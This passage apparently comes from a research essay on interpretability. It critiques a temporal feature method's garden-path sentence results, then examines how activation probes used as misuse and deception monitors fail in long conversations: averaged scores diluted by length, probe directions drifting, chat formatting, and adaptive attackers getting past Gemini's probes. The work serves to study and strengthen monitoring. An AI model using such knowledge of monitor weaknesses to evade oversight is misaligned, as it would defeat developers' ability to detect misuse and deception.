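| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable part was much more similar for words in the same event than for words in different events. The ordinary autoencoders mainly grouped identical words, such as every "and". In chat transcripts, the predictable part separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed much more smoothly over a conversation. This helps track slow changes, though any running average of past activations would also change more smoothly.

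The method's best-known result concerns garden-path sentences, which readers tend to parse incorrectly at first. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is a verb. When Lubana and colleagues grouped words by the similarity of their codes, the groups from the predictable part matched the correct grammar, while an ordinary autoencoder grouped "the old man" together. They then compared 50 garden-path sentences with 50 unambiguous controls, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between subject, verb and object were nearly the same for both kinds of sentence in the predictable part, but differed greatly in the other codes.

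This is weaker evidence of correct parsing than it seems. When the model reads "man", it has not read "the boat", so the activation there is the same as in "The old man sat down", and no code can extract the right grammar from it. Lubana and colleagues recognise this and argue that the code has to allow for both readings. But a code that mostly averages earlier words would also give similar results for "The old man" and "The sailors man", because it responds little to any single word. A better test would check whether the code reflects the correct grammar at "boat", where the model has the information, and whether changing the code there changes the continuation.

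Temporal Feature Analysis does not address the flip in factuality either. It relaxes the assumption that features at different positions are independent, but it still uses one dictionary for the whole text. If a direction means one thing at the start of a conversation and another at the end, the method will give it the same label in both places.

### Fixed probes as monitors

Probes add little compute because they only score activations the model has already computed, so developers use them to monitor for misuse or deception. But a probe calibrated on short prompts can fail in long conversations in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

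Length alone can make a probe fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks did badly on long ones. One reason is that averaging scores over a long text dilutes the harmful part. If 100 harmful tokens score 8 each and all others score 0, the average is 4 in a prompt of 200 tokens but only 0.08 in one of 10,000. The researchers got better results by taking the highest score instead of an average, although they also needed varied training data. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model gave fewer errors than using the probe or the language model alone. Google now uses such probes in Gemini, but they do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

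Taking a probe's highest score over a long text helps find a harmful passage, but it doesn't help if the probe's direction has come to represent something else. By the end of the chakras conversation, a monitor built on the factuality direction would have scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones.

A probe can also fail while its margin stays positive. In the consciousness conversation, the scores of all answers moved somewhat towards "non-factual". This shift does not show up in the margin, which is the difference between two answers' scores. A monitor with a fixed alarm threshold does not have both answers to compare, so it could start flagging true statements. The chat format can also affect a probe's accuracy. The probe that Sturgeon and colleagues trained on plain text still ranked true statements above false ones in chat-formatted text 92% of the time at layer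 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

One safeguard would be to ask a few questions with known answers during a conversation and check that the probe still classifies them correctly. The questions would have to concern the topic under discussion, and someone would need to know the true answers. In both conversations with Gemma, the probe would have classified general science questions correctly while being wrong about that topic.

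A more practical remedy is to broaden the probe's training data. The probe from von Klinski and colleagues did better than its predecessors because its training set included true answers that broke an instruction, so it could not rely on compliance as a proxy for truth. Training sets could also include true and false statements from the middle and end of long conversations in which the model is playing a role. Whether one direction can remain accurate across all such conversations is an open question, and a probe that is accurate on one set may still fail on another.
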